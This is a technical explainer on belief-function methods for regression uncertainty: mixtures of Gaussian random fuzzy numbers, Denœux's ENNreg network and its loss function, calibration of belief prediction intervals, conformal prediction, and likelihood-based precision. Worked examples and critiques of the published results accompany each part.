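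A mixture of GRFNs can have several peaks. Each component has a probability, and the mixture's belief and plausibility are the averages of its components' beliefs and plausibilities, weighted by these probabilities. Combining two mixtures with soft normalization means combining every component of the first with every component of the second and multiplying each pair's probability by 1 minus its degree of conflict. The number of components grows quickly. For example, combining ten two-component mixtures produces 1,024 components.

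Mixtures can solve the problem with the sources at 0 and 100. Suppose each source is reliable with probability 0.9 and otherwise provides no information. Each then becomes a mixture, with probability 0.9 on its GRFN and 0.1 on a vacuous GRFN. If both sources are reliable, combining them gives the GRFN centred on 50, which has probability 0.81 before any adjustment for conflict. Soft normalization reduces this probability to practically zero, and rescaling the rest gives probability 0.474 to the GRFN centred on 0, 0.474 to the GRFN centred on 100 and 0.053 to the vacuous GRFN. Hard normalization would have left the GRFN centred on 50 with its probability of 0.81. The improvement therefore requires both soft normalization and an explicit allowance for unreliable sources.

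Outside these families, combination usually has no exact formula and requires simulation. UMR CNRS 7253 lists a June 2026 paper by Denœux, *Combining Random Fuzzy Sets via Rejection Sampling*. Rejection sampling is a standard technique that draws candidates at random and keeps only some, and it suits soft normalization well. One draws an interpretation from each source, multiplies the two possibility distributions, and keeps the pair with a probability equal to the height of the product. The kept pairs follow the soft-normalized distribution, and the share of rejected pairs estimates κ. For two GRFNs with equal means, variances of 1 and precisions of 10, about 30% of pairs are kept. If the means are 0 and 100 instead, in practice no pair would ever be kept.

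## How does an evidential regression network compute and learn its three outputs?

ENNreg, Denœux's evidential neural network for regression, takes an input x and outputs a GRFN for the outcome, with mean μ(x), variance σ²(x) and precision h(x). The network contains prototypes, which are points in the input space, each with its own simple prediction. For a new input, ENNreg turns each prototype's prediction into a GRFN, lowers the GRFN's precision if the prototype is far from the input, and combines all the GRFNs. Training adjusts the prototypes' positions and predictions to fit the data.

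### From nearest neighbours to prototypes

The design began with classification, where the task is to predict a category. In 1995 Denœux published an evidential nearest-neighbour rule, later reprinted as *A k-Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Denœux, 2008). The rule finds the training cases most similar to a new case and treats each one as a piece of evidence about the class, like the sensor readings of the coin. For a neighbour of class A, it assigns some mass to A and the rest to the whole set of classes, with less mass on A the more distant the neighbour is. Dempster's rule then combines the evidence from all the neighbours. If there are three neighbours, all of class A but very distant, almost all the combined mass stays on the whole set, which is close to complete ignorance, whereas an ordinary vote would give A 100% of the votes.

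The nearest-neighbour rule has to store and search the training data. Denœux's evidential classifier of 2000 replaced the training cases with a smaller number of prototypes. Each prototype had degrees of membership in the classes, and training could improve its position.

Regression was harder because Dempster's rule is awkward to apply to continuous quantities. Denœux (2022), in *An Evidential Neural Network Model for Regression Based on Random Fuzzy Numbers*, describes two earlier attempts. A network from 1997 divided the range of outcomes into intervals and treated them as classes, which lost some accuracy. EVREG, a method that Petit-Renaud and Denœux published in 2004, returned to using nearest neighbours. For each neighbour, it assigned some mass to the observed outcome and the rest to the whole range. EVREG could handle doubtful training data, such as readings from an unreliable sensor,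 but nearest-neighbour methods work poorly with many inputs because hardly any two cases are close. GRFNs made a prototype network for regression practical. Denœux presented the first version of this network, ENNreg, in October 2022 and a fuller one in 2023.

### From an input to three numbers

Let w₁, …, w_K be the K prototypes. For an input x, ENNreg performs four steps.

1. It computes the similarity between x and each prototype, s_k(x) = exp(−γ_k² ‖x − w_k‖²), where ‖x − w_k‖ is the straight-line distance. The similarity is 1 at the prototype and falls towards 0 with distance, faster for a larger γ_k.
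2. It computes each prototype's local prediction, μ_k(x) = β_k · x + β_k0, which is a linear function of the inputs.
3. It forms a GRFN for each prototype, with mean μ_k(x), variance σ_k² and precision s_k(x)h_k.
4. It combines the K GRFNs by the product-intersection rule with hard normalization.

The result is

h(x) = Σ s_k(x)h_k

μ(x) = Σ s_k(x)h_k μ_k(x) / h(x)

σ²(x) = Σ s_k(x)² h_k² σ_k² / h(x)²,

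where each sum runs over all the prototypes. Distance enters only through the precision. A very distant prototype has a precision near zero, so its GRFN is almost vacuous and hardly affects the total.

The formulas are easier to read if we write v_k = s_k(x)h_k / h(x) for each prototype's share of the total precision. The shares add up to 1, and

μ(x) = Σ v_k μ_k(x) and σ²(x) = Σ v_k² σ_k².

When an input is far from all the prototypes, the shares still add up to 1, so the mean and the variance look ordinary and only h(x) indicates the distance. Multiplying every h_k by the same constant changes h(x) but not the shares, so the overall level of precision does not affect the mean or the variance.

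Each prototype has a single γ_k for all inputs, so an irrelevant input counts as much towards distance as a crucial one. The prediction for a hospital patient with one strange but medically meaningless entry in their record would have low precision. The units of the inputs also affect the distance, so Denœux rescaled every input to a standard deviation of 1 in the 2023 experiments.

ENNreg extends the radial basis function (RBF) network, an older model whose output is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions of the input's distances to a set of centres. ENNreg adds the local slopes β_k, the variance and the precision. If every slope is zero, μ(x) is exactly the output of an RBF network with normalized outputs. The computation needed for one prediction grows in proportion to the number of inputs times the number of prototypes, as it does for an RBF network. On the five datasets where Denœux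 timed both, ENNreg trained faster than the RBF network, probably because its greater flexibility let it converge sooner.

At the other extreme, if every γ_k is zero, all similarities equal 1 for every input. The mean is then a linear function of the inputs, and the variance and precision are constant, so the network cannot be used to detect unusual inputs.

### An example with two prototypes

This example network has one input variable and two prototypes, at 0 and 4. Both prototypes have γ² = 0.25, h = 10 and σ² = 1. Their slopes are zero, so the first always predicts 0 and the second always predicts 4. The table shows the network's outputs for three input values. It also shows √(π/2h), which is half the gap between the lower and upper expectations, and the belief that the outcome lies within 2 units of the mean.

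| Input x | Similarity to 0 | Similarity to 4 | μ(x) | σ²(x) | h(x) | √(π/2h) | Bel(μ ± 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 10.2 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 2 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00012 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.0012 | 36 | 0.001 |

At x = 0, the nearby prototype has 98% of the total precision, so the output is close to that prototype's own GRFN.

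At x = 10, both prototypes are far away, but the one at 4 is much closer than the other, so its share is nearly 1. The network therefore predicts 4 with a variance of 1, which looks as reliable as a prediction made right next to a prototype. But the precision is more than 8,000 times lower than at x = 0. The expected outcome is uncertain by 36 units in each direction, and the belief in the interval from 2 to 6 is only 0.001.

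The precision is low whether or not the prediction is good. Suppose the true outcome equals x on average and both prototypes have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The prediction at x = 10 is then correct, but the precision is still 0.0012.

It depends heavily on γ. With γ² = 0.01 instead of 0.25, the precision at x = 10 is 10.7, slightly higher than the original network's precision of 10.2 at a prototype. Training fits γ to the outcomes where there are data, and there are no training cases near x = 10 to show whether the resulting precision is sensible there. The warning can work in practice. In a 2022 simulation, Denœux trained ten prototypes on 200 cases with inputs between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 4, and the prediction intervals widened in the gap between −1 and 1.

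At x = 2, both prototypes have a variance of 1, but the combined variance is 0.5, because the combined centre is the average of two independent random centres and averaging them halves the variance. With K equally similar prototypes, the variance would shrink by a factor of K. But σ²(x) is meant to describe the spread of outcomes, and outcomes halfway between two prototypes need not be less noisy than outcomes near one. The smaller variance would be right if the prototypes were independent measurements of one fixed quantity.

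If outcomes at x = 2 are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, about 95.4% of them fall between 0 and 4. A normal distribution with the network's mean and variance would put 99.5% in that interval. The network's low precision reduces its belief in the interval to 95.9%, which corrects most of the error but is still slightly above the true frequency. This belief is also higher than the belief in the equally wide interval at x = 0, although x = 2 is further from the nearest prototype.

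Training can partly make up for this by raising the prototypes' variances. If both are 2, the combined variance at x = 2 is 1, as it should be, but at x = 0 it is 1.93. Training compensates better when the similarities fall off slowly, because the shares then change little from one input to the next. In a 2023 simulation, Denœux trained 30 prototypes on 300 cases whose standard deviation rose steadily from 0 to 0.71. The network's σ(x) was slightly too high but followed the rise well. The halving is therefore a defect of the formula, but training can largely compensate for it where data are plentiful.

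As with the sources at 0 and 100, disagreement between the local predictions does not raise the variance. At x = 2, an equal mixture of the two normal distributions would have a variance of 5. ENNreg's average describes the data better if the outcome rises smoothly from 0 to 4, while the mixture is better if outcomes at x = 2 fall into two groups, one near 0 and one near 4, which a single GRFN cannot represent.

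### The loss function

ENNreg needs a training score that involves all three outputs. The negative log-likelihood won't do, because it uses the density of a probability distribution and has no place for the precision. Denœux replaced the density with belief and plausibility. A GRFN with a finite precision gives any exact value a belief of zero, so the loss uses a small interval from y − ε to y + ε around the observed outcome y:

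L = −λ ln Bel([y − ε, y + ε]) − (1 − λ) ln Pl([y − ε, y + ε]).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and training minimises the average of L over the training cases.

If the loss used only belief (λ = 1), the precision h would be useless. For a given mean and variance, the belief in an interval is highest when h is infinite, so infinite precision would always give the lowest loss, even at inputs about which the network had learned almost nothing. With infinite precision, the loss would be the ordinary negative log-likelihood, up to a constant.

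Using plausibility alone (λ = 0) would instead let a network reach a perfect score of zero by being vacuous everywhere, since every interval would then have plausibility 1.

Denœux therefore uses both terms, and a smaller λ favours more cautious predictions. If all three outputs could be chosen freely for a single case, the loss would still be lowest when the mean equals the observed outcome, the variance is near zero and the precision is infinite. A network that outputs only a mean and a variance has the same problem at an input with one observation. ENNreg reduces this problem by making many cases share each prototype.

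### Which precision gives the lowest loss?

According to Denœux, when the mean and the variance are fixed and λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest at some finite precision, and this precision decreases as the error grows. Whether this is true at the usual settings depends on whether the formula for belief includes the term d, which is part of the full formula but was left out of Denœux's 2022 preprint.

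Take a prediction with a variance of 1 that misses the outcome by 1, with λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The two formulas give these losses:

| Precision h | Loss with the shorter formula | Loss with the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.48 | 14.76 |
| 18 | 5.04 | 12.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.17 | 8.87 |
| infinite | 5.33 | 5.33 |

With the shorter formula and a prediction error of 1, the loss is lowest at a precision h of about 18. If the error is 5, the best precision falls to about 1.8, as Denœux describes. With the full formula, the loss keeps falling as h grows for both errors, so the best precision is infinite.

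The reason is that the interval is narrow, extending only 0.01 to each side. A bell curve with precision 18 still has a height of 0.61 at a distance of 0.24 from its centre, so the true belief in the interval is only about 0.0000015. The shorter formula overstates this belief by a factor of about 3,000. With the full formula, raising the precision increases the belief so much that the plausibility term, which has a weight of only 0.1, cannot outweigh the gain.

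The loss curves in Denœux's 2023 paper match the shorter formula. With λ = 1, a prediction error of 1 and h = 0.001, the shorter formula gives a loss of 12 and the full formula gives 23, and the vertical axis of the published plot ends at 12. The precisions in the 2023 simulation, roughly 100 to 600, are also far below the enormous values the full formula would push them towards. The missing term is therefore probably part of the reason the published networks have moderate precisions.

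The outputs do not depend on the formula for belief, and a loss built on the shorter formula may still train a useful network, but the quantity that λ weights is then not belief as the theory defines it. Training ENNreg with the full formula at λ = 0.9 should produce very high precisions unless a penalty limits them, making the network close to an ordinary one that predicts a mean and a variance. In the example above, a moderate precision gives a lower loss than an infinite one only if λ is about 0.3 or less.

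### Two penalties

With p inputs, each prototype has 2p + 4 parameters: p coordinates, p slopes, an intercept, γ_k, σ_k² and h_k. The Boston housing data, one of Denœux's test sets, have 13 inputs and 506 cases. For these data, a network with 30 prototypes has 900 parameters, nearly twice the number of cases, so it could easily fit noise.

Denœux adds two penalties to the average loss:

(ξ/K) Σ h_k + (ρ/K) Σ γ_k².

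The penalty with coefficient ξ pushes the prototypes' precisions towards zero. A prototype with precision h_k = 0 is vacuous for every input, so it has no effect on the output. A user can therefore start with more prototypes than necessary and use ξ to limit how many have an effect. A larger ξ also makes the predictions less precise and so more cautious.

The penalty with coefficient ρ pushes every γ_k towards zero, and the network towards a plain linear model. This can prevent overfitting, but a smaller γ_k also makes the precision fall more slowly with distance. A user who raises ρ to get smoother predictions therefore gets a weaker warning about unusual inputs, as the example with γ² = 0.01 shows.

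Denœux chose ξ and ρ by cross-validation, which trains the network on part of the data and measures its errors on the rest. The 2023 simulation instead used a separate validation set, with mean squared error as the criterion. Because this error depends only on μ(x), minimising it can lead to a value of ξ that greatly lowers the precision, or a value of ρ that greatly stretches its range. A criterion that also checks the intervals would make more sense for a user who wants h(x) as a warning.

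Since h depends on the unit of the outcome, the same ξ penalises precision far less if hospital stays are measured in hours instead of days. Standardising the outcome or retuning ξ after such a change is safer.

### Starting values and usual settings

Gradient-based training improves the parameters in small steps and can end in a poor solution if the starting values are bad. ENNreg therefore sets them by clustering the training inputs with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides cases into K groups around K centres. Each centre becomes a prototype. Its intercept and variance are the mean and variance of the outcomes in its group, its slopes are zero and its precision h_k is 1. γ_k² starts at 1/(2D), where D is the mean squared distance of the group's cases from their centre, so a case at the typical distance √D has a similarity of 0.61. The starting network is therefore an RBF network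 that blends local averages. Training then adjusts all the parameters, including the positions of the prototypes.

| Setting | Usual value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| K | 30, or 100 for two of the ten test datasets | Number of prototypes at the start |
| λ | 0.9 | Weight of belief against plausibility |
| ε | 0.01 standard deviations of the outcome | Half-width of the interval in the loss |
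| ξ | Tuned for each dataset | Penalty on precision |
| ρ | Tuned for each dataset | Penalty on γ², which favours a linear model |

Denœux found that performance depended little on ε and λ, and a July 2026 lecture by Denœux still gives the same typical values for both. The shorter formula would explain why ε has little effect. When ε is small, changing it mostly adds a constant to that version of the loss, so the best parameters stay nearly the same. With the full formula, ε also affects which precisions the belief term favours, so the finding may not carry over.

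### The evreg package

Denœux's R package evreg implements the network. Its function ENNreg trains a model, ENNreg_cv tunes ξ and ρ by cross-validation, and ENNreg_holdout tunes them on held-out data. Both tuning functions return root mean squared errors, so they share the weakness described above. For new inputs, the predict function returns the mean, the standard deviation, the precision, and the lower and upper expectations.

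The defaults in Denœux's May 2024 manual match the published values of λ and ε, but ξ and ρ default to zero. Calling ENNreg with 30 prototypes and no further options therefore produces a network without either penalty, unlike the networks in the published experiments. By default, the package runs k-means from 100 random starts and then trains on all the cases at once. For larger datasets, it can train on small batches, as Denœux did for the largest of the ten test sets, which has 8,192 cases.

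Users can check which belief formula their copy of the package applies to intervals. For the interval from −2 to 2 and a GRFN with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and precision 0.1, the function Bel should return 0.084, not 0.204. The training code may compute belief separately, so this check does not show which loss the network minimises.

### Are the prototypes independent evidence?

For GRFNs, the product-intersection rule assumes that the random centres are independent of one another. ENNreg's prototypes hardly satisfy this assumption, because a single training run fits all of them to the same data. For example, one wrongly recorded outcome between two prototypes can shift both of their predictions in the same direction.

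Destercke and Dubois write in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions* that Dempster's rule is justified only for sources that are independent and reliable. When the dependence between sources is unknown, researchers usually ask for an idempotent rule, under which combining a piece of evidence with itself changes nothing. The product-intersection rule is not idempotent, so adding an exact copy of the prototype at 0 to the two-prototype network raises the precision at x = 0 from 10.2 to 20.2 and lowers the variance from 0.96 to 0.49.

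The best defence is that training sets all the precisions and variances together, so it can compensate for the copies. For example, two copies with h = 5 and σ² = 2 each have the same combined effect as one prototype with h = 10 and σ² = 1. The combined output can therefore fit the data well even if the prototypes are far from independent. This defence is fair for inputs similar to the training data, but it treats the prototypes' individual GRFNs as adjustable parts of a formula. The theory of evidence then no longer guarantees that h(x) measures the amount of evidence, and only tests of the outputs can show whether it does.

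Denœux has since developed rules that need weaker assumptions. *Combination of dependent and partially reliable Gaussian random fuzzy numbers* (Denœux, 2024) describes the dependence between any number of GRFNs by a matrix of correlations. It also introduces two kinds of discounting, which weaken evidence from a partly reliable source, and an operation that minimises conflict.

Correlation between the two random centres could correct the variance in the two-prototype example. If the centres have correlation r, their average at x = 2 has variance (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5 when they are independent and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. The correct variance is 1 if the outcomes are equally noisy everywhere. But under hard normalization, the precisions still add up when the centres are correlated, because the rule still multiplies the bell curves. An exact copy of a prototype would still double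 its contribution to h(x). Preventing this would require discounting or a different way of combining the curves.

In the 2024 paper, Denœux used the new rules to combine predictions made from different sets of inputs, rather than to combine the prototypes inside one network. He found that tuning the correlations and the discounting improved the combined predictions. Thirty prototypes have 435 pairwise correlations, which would be hard to estimate from a few hundred cases without a simplifying assumption. The July 2026 lecture still presents ENNreg with the original rule.

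Work on classification suggests that good predictions alone cannot determine which belief function lies behind them. Pichon, Diène and colleagues (2024), in *r-ERBFN*, studied RBF networks that output class probabilities. Earlier work had shown that such a network is equivalent to one that pools evidence for and against each class by Dempster's rule and then converts the result into probabilities. Pichon and colleagues found that a single network corresponds to a set of belief functions, one for each assumed correlation between the evidence for a class and the evidence against it. Dempster's rule assumes independence, but the network performed better when they optimised the correlations instead.

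## Do the prediction intervals contain the truth as often as they claim?

The simplest test of prediction intervals is to measure their coverage, the share that contain the actual outcome, and compare it with their stated level. Out of 1,000 intervals for the length of a hospital stay at the 90% level, about 900 should contain the actual length. The test needs only the network's outputs and new data, so it works whether or not ENNreg's prototypes are independent evidence.

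### Ordinary and evidential calibration

A network that predicts a normal distribution gives a central interval for every level α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.9, the interval extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side of the mean. The predictions are *calibrated* if the coverage is close to α at every level.

A GRFN gives an interval a belief and a plausibility instead of a single probability. Denœux therefore uses the *belief prediction interval* at level α, the interval μ(x) ± a(x) with a degree of belief of exactly α. By his definition, the predictions are calibrated if

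P(the α-level interval contains the outcome) ≥ α, for every α.

This condition is one-sided because evidence that supports neither the interval nor its complement adds nothing to the interval's degree of belief, so the interval can contain the outcome at a rate higher than that degree of belief.

A finite precision can only lower the belief in an interval, so a belief interval is at least as wide as the ordinary interval with the same mean, variance and level. The table shows 90% belief intervals for a GRFN with μ = 0 and σ² = 1, and their coverage if the outcome has a standard normal distribution.

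| Precision h | 90% belief interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | ±1.64 | 90% |
| 10 | ±2.08 | 96.2% |
| 1 | ±3.25 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | ±7.7 | almost 100% |

All four rows satisfy Denœux's definition, although the last interval is more than four times as wide as necessary. A vacuous GRFN also satisfies it, so a network can meet the definition just by predicting wide enough intervals. Denœux adds that predictions are more precise when their coverage is closer to α.

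A calibration plot shows the observed coverage on the vertical axis against the level α on the horizontal axis, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. If intervals at level 0.5 contain 70% of the outcomes, the point lies above the diagonal and the intervals are too wide. Points below the diagonal show that the intervals are too narrow. Both are errors for ordinary intervals, but only intervals that are too narrow violate evidential calibration.

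The evreg package computes both kinds of interval and their coverage on test data. For the GRFN with h = 1 in the table, the shorter belief formula from the 2022 preprint would give a 90% interval of ±2.80 instead of ±3.25, but the true belief of the ±2.80 interval is only 0.81.

### Results for ENNreg

In the 2023 simulation with 300 training cases, both the ordinary and the belief intervals were calibrated when checked on 300 validation cases, and the belief intervals were slightly more cautious. Denœux had also used the validation cases to choose the penalties ξ and ρ, so this was not a fully independent test.

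He then drew calibration plots for four real datasets: Boston house prices, building energy efficiency, concrete strength and red wine quality. Where the belief intervals were too wide or too narrow, he multiplied every precision h(x) by a constant c. For example, if h = 1 and σ² = 1, c = 2 narrows the 90% interval from ±3.25 to ±2.71, and c = 0.1 widens it to ±7.7.

| Dataset | Before adjustment | Factor c |
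|---|---|---|
| Boston | Belief intervals too wide | 2 |
| Energy | Belief intervals too wide | 2 |
| Concrete | Belief intervals too narrow | 0.1 |
| Wine | Ordinary intervals already cover enough | infinite |

The factors differ so much that the raw level of h(x) is a poor guide to how wide an interval should be. A user would have to adjust that level for each dataset.

The Concrete result also makes h harder to interpret. Each belief interval contains the ordinary interval at the same level, so the ordinary intervals must have been too narrow as well. The predicted variance may have been too small, or the predicted means may have been further off than the variance allowed for. Cutting h to a tenth widens the intervals in either case. But if the variance was the problem, then h, the parameter for epistemic uncertainty, is compensating for an error in the estimate of aleatory uncertainty.

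On the Wine dataset, an infinite c turns the output into an ordinary normal distribution. Denœux concludes that the precision can be ignored there, because the mean and variance describe the uncertainty adequately. Average coverage on this dataset therefore gives no reason to prefer a GRFN to a normal distribution.

### How Denœux chose the factor

Denœux set c so that the plotted curve lies above the diagonal but as close to it as possible. He mentions no separate data for this choice, so the adjusted curves appear to show how well c fits the plotted cases, not how the adjusted intervals would perform on new ones. The unadjusted curves do not have this problem.

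A single rounded constant that has to work at every level at once leaves little room for overfitting. Still, a curve placed just above the diagonal on one sample can easily fall below it on another. Each of Denœux's test sets contains a tenth of the Boston data, or about 51 cases. If the true coverage is 90%, the coverage measured on 51 cases has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Denœux repeated the split 20 times, but doesn't say whether the plots pool the results.

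Finding a suitable c is also weak evidence for the network, because a small enough c makes any belief intervals wide enough. A proper test would choose c on one set of cases and measure coverage on another. Denœux reported no such test in the July 2026 lecture. The lecture repeats the plots for Boston and Energy but omits the one for Concrete, where the raw intervals failed. The evreg manual describes no function for choosing c.

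### What average coverage leaves open

Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are routine cases and 10% have a rare condition. If the 90% prediction intervals contain the true length of stay for 96% of the routine patients but only 36% of the others, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.90. The calibration plot looks perfect at the 90% level, although the intervals miss the true length of stay for most patients with the rare condition.

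This matters for ENNreg because h(x) is supposed to help with unusual inputs. Random test sets contain few such inputs, so these contribute little to the average. A network with the same precision everywhere could produce an equally good plot. Multiplying h(x) by c doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the ratio of the precisions at any two inputs.

A more informative test would measure coverage separately for cases with low and high h(x). *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (Chen and Ferson, 2026) defines a similar measure, *distance-stratified coverage*, which groups test cases by distance from the training data and calculates the coverage in each group. This can reveal intervals that are too narrow far from the training data, even if the overall coverage is right.

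Coverage at a single input is even harder to check, because the check requires many outcomes for patients with identical records. Most datasets have at most one outcome for any given record.

### Cella and Martin's stricter definition

Denœux's definition tests only intervals centred on the prediction, but users may care about other statements, such as "the stay will exceed 14 days". *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems* (Cella and Martin, 2021) proposes two definitions that cover every statement about the outcome.

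Predictions are *valid* if, for every statement fixed in advance and every β between 0 and 1, the probability that the statement gets a belief of at least 1 − β and turns out false is at most β. They are *uniformly valid* if this limit also holds for someone who chooses the statement after seeing the prediction. Cella and Martin use a betting example: an opponent who knows the data can look for the bet on which the predictor is most mistaken. Uniform validity is equivalent to a condition on the contour function pl:

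P(pl(Y) ≤ β) ≤ β, for every β.

Cella and Martin prove that, under a mild technical condition, a predictor whose output is always a single probability distribution cannot be valid for every possible data-generating process. The condition ensures that there is a statement whose predicted probability stays below some limit, such as 0.8, whatever the data. For some processes that statement is true 99% of the time, so the predictor gives a true statement a probability below 0.8 in 99% of cases, which is more often than validity allows. The result concerns guarantees that need almost no assumptions, so it doesn't show that a Bayesian with a good model will predict badly.

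GRFNs are not single distributions, but they fail uniform validity because their contours can peak below 1. If a network always gave GRFNs with σ² = 1 and h = 10, whose contour peaks at 0.30, the plausibility of the true outcome would be at most 0.30 in every case. Uniform validity allows a plausibility that low in at most 30% of cases.

Denœux considers the weaker definition too weak to be useful. He objects that the stronger one seems to hold only for *consonant* belief functions, which come from a single possibility distribution. Cella and Martin suspect the same but have no proof. Uniform validity implies evidential calibration, because a belief interval is one of the statements someone could choose after seeing the prediction. The reverse does not hold, because a network can have calibrated intervals around its mean and still regularly misjudge the chance of a very long stay.

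In 2022, Denœux planned to compare ENNreg with Cella and Martin's method. The 2023 paper discusses their definitions but does not include that comparison.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, adjusts the intervals of any model so that their average coverage has a guarantee. Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026), in *CREDO*, use the common *split* version. With absolute errors as scores, it works as follows:

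1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set of m cases.
2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. For each calibration case, compute the absolute error |y − μ(x)|.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and let τ be the one in position (m + 1)α, rounded up.
5. For a new input, report the interval μ(x) ± τ.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.9, τ is the 90th smallest error. If we rank a new case's error together with these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. So it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the outcome. This argument holds for any sample size and any model, though a bad model gives wide intervals.

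The data must be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If the hospital starts to admit a different kind of patient, the guarantee no longer applies. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites weighted versions that restore the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes, if one can estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become. The data can't be used to estimate this for an input unlike any they contain.

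The guarantee is also an average over inputs and over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, one system's long-run coverage can easily be 87% or 93%. Cella and Martin stress that the guarantee does not apply to any particular input.

The same ranks yield a belief function. Suppose a candidate outcome lies 5 days from the prediction, and 19 of the 99 calibration errors are at least that large. Counting the candidate gives 20 out of 100, so its plausibility is 0.20. Repeating this for every candidate produces a curve that equals 1 at the prediction. Cella and Martin treat such a curve as a possibility distribution. Their version also uses the candidate when fitting the model, and the resulting belief function is uniformly valid. *Learning Calibrated Belief Functions from Conformal Predictions* (Martin Bordini, Destercke and Quost) uses the ranks the same way for classification.

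But with absolute errors as scores, the split version produces the same curve at every input, shifted to the new prediction, so the interval for a patient unlike any in the data is as wide as for a routine case. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau (2026) proves more generally that, for common split methods in regression, uncertainty measures based on the corresponding sets of distributions cannot distinguish between inputs.

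*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh et al., 2026) found a trace of epistemic uncertainty by comparing the full and split versions of conformal prediction. The full version refits the model with each candidate outcome added to the data. When the model has learned little about an input, its prediction shifts easily towards any added candidate, so the full version accepts more outcomes. The difference in size between the full and split sets is related to the variance of a Bayesian model's predictions, although the full version also trains on more data, which tends to make its sets smaller.

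### Adding a guarantee to imprecise predictions

Most recent work instead starts with a model that represents epistemic uncertainty, then uses conformal prediction to correct its intervals. *CREDO* builds an interval from a credal set of plausible distributions and then moves each end outward by τ. The width has three parts: the average width under a single distribution (aleatory), the extra width due to disagreement between distributions (epistemic), and the correction 2τ.

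Cabezas and colleagues tested two variants on 12 datasets, and both reached the target coverage of 90%. On the Concrete dataset, the *CREDO* intervals were 9% to 15% wider for outliers than for typical cases, while those from a standard conformal method were 17% narrower. However, on a dataset about superconductors, the standard method widened its intervals for outliers slightly more than *CREDO* did. The coverage guarantee applies only to the total width, and would hold even if the division into aleatory and epistemic parts were wrong.

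Chen and Ferson aim for coverage far from the training data by widening the bounds on the predicted distribution as distance grows. Their method covered every test outcome on all eight datasets, both near the data and far from it, but this shows caution more than calibration because the bounds were very wide. On Concrete, for nearby cases, the average gap between the bounds was 2.5 times the range of the middle 90% of outcomes. For distant cases, it was 13 times that range.

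*ConfEviSurrogate* (2025) and *CalPro* (2026) add a conformal step to deep evidential regression, in which a network outputs a distribution over means and variances. Despite its name, deep evidential regression does not use belief functions. *Evidential time-to-event prediction with calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) addresses calibration for survival times predicted with GRFNs.

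Denœux chooses c by eye, but ranking calibration cases could also set it. For the 90% level, suppose we have 99 calibration cases that played no part in training. For each case, we find the largest c at which the belief interval still contains the outcome, counting c as infinite if the ordinary interval contains it. We then sort these values from largest to smallest and use the 90th. By the same argument as before, a new exchangeable case has at least a 90% chance of falling inside its interval. Different levels may give different values of c, and the smallest of them preserves the guarantee at every chosen level. With a finite c, the intervals would still vary with σ²(x) and h(x), but on data like Wine the procedure would probably return an infinite c, which would remove the effect of h(x).

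## Can the precision be derived from the likelihood instead?

ENNreg's precision h(x) depends on distances to prototypes, a loss function and two penalties, and Denœux still had to rescale it by factors from 0.1 to infinity to get suitable intervals. *Uncertainty Quantification in Regression Neural Networks Using Likelihood-Based Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2024) derives a precision from statistical theory instead. Its method, *evidential likelihood-based inference*, needs no prototypes. It treats an ordinary network as a statistical model with unknown weights and calculates how closely the training data determine them. Denœux published a longer version in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* in 2025.

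### Relative likelihood

The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability, or density, that the model would assign to the observed data if the parameter had that value. The relative likelihood is this likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any value. Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses. This result is most probable if the chance of heads is 0.7, so 0.7 has a relative likelihood of 1. A fair coin would produce this result 44% as often, so 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.44. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, the relative likelihood of 0.5 falls to 0.0003.

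Glenn Shafer proposed in 1976 to read this curve as the plausibility of each parameter value. Its peak is always 1, so it is a possibility distribution. Without data it equals 1 everywhere, so the untossed coin needs no prior. A cube also gets the same relative likelihood whether we describe it by its side or its volume. However, likelihoods do not fit Dempster's rule, on which Shafer's theory relied. *Random fuzzy sets and belief functions* (Denœux, 2023) gives this mismatch as one reason for the more general theory.

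Predicting an outcome also requires a model of the noise. A *prediction equation* Y = φ(x, θ, U) writes the outcome Y as a function of the input x, the unknown parameters θ and a noise variable U with a known probability distribution. For each noise value u, the possibility of an outcome y is the highest relative likelihood among the parameter values for which φ(x, θ, u) = y. This gives one possibility distribution for each u, and because u is random, these distributions form a random fuzzy set. Kanjanatarakul, Sriboonchitta and Denœux developed an earlier version in *Prediction of future observations using belief functions* (2016) and proved that, under some assumptions, it is asymptotically consistent for independent draws from one distribution.

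### Predicting the next measurement

Suppose we have n independent measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known variance σ². If their average is ȳ, the relative likelihood of θ is

exp(−n(θ − ȳ)² / (2σ²)),

a bell curve with centre ȳ and precision n/σ². The next measurement is Y = θ + σU, where U has a standard normal distribution. A noise value u shifts the curve's centre to ȳ + σu and leaves its width alone. The prediction is therefore exactly a GRFN with mean ȳ, variance σ² and precision h = n/σ².

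A Bayesian with a flat prior reaches a closely related answer. After the n measurements, θ has a normal distribution with mean ȳ and variance σ²/n, which equals 1/h. Adding the noise gives Y a normal distribution with mean ȳ and variance σ² + 1/h. If p(y) is its density, the GRFN's contour function is

pl(y) = √(2π/h) × p(y).

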